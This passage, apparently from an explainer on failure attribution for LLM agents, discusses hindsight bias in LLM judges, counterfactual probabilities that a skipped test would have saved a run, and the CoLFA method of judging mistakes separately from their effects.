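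A judge reads one run and doesn't calculate success rates from thousands, so we can't use the argument to estimate how large the judge's error will be. He et al. expected the bias to move blame to later steps, and blame did move that way. But a collider can make an effect look too large or too small. The judges' preference for late steps could also come from something simpler, such as a tendency to blame the step where the failure becomes obvious.

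### When hindsight is the right view

Someone who wants to repair a failed run has good reason to use its outcome. He et al. themselves define a quantity that uses the outcome, the probability that a better action would have saved the run, given that the run failed.

At step 6 of the date-parsing run, the agent had a 70% chance of success if it ran the test and a 10% chance if it moved on without it. Before the outcome is known, running the test therefore raises the chance of success by 60 percentage points. If the agent moved on and failed, theVALUE of the test for that run has to be calculated from the failures alone. Out of 100 runs without the test, 90 would fail, and between 60 and 70 of those would have succeeded with it. The probability that the test would have saved this particular run is therefore between 67% and 78%. The 60-point figure is also correct, but it doesn't measure that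 probability.

A judge also needs to see later steps to know which information was relevant. The passage that named the governor of Hawaii looked useless until the agent's next search.

Even with hindsight, developers have to decide which step they are looking for. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes the first error that led to failure from the step whose correction would have avoided the failure. A judge that correctly identifies that first error can still lose points on Who&When.

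The prefix is the right basis for judging whether the agent acted well. A judge that knows how the run ended may mark down a reasonable search because it found nothing, and a developer who discouraged such searches would make the agent worse. The prefix is also the right basis for comparing how carefully different agents work, since an agent shouldn't lose marks for lacking information it could not have had.

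*CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) combines the two views. Its judge uses the agent's task and the information available at a step to decide whether the action was a mistake, then uses later steps to decide how much the mistake mattered. In tests with two different judge models, the method found the labelled step more often than any of ten earlier methods. It beat the best by 1.8 to 3.3 percentage points and used 66% to 90% fewer tokens. However, it also selects and shortens the record, so the gain may not come from judging mistakes separately from their effects.

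Their judge also answers both questions in a single call that includes the later steps, so hindsight can still affect its assessment of the original action. Developers could avoid this by making two calls. The first would show the judge only the prefix and the action, and would produce the score for local correctness. The second would show it the whole run and the outcome, and developers would use its answer to choose which steps to test by replay.
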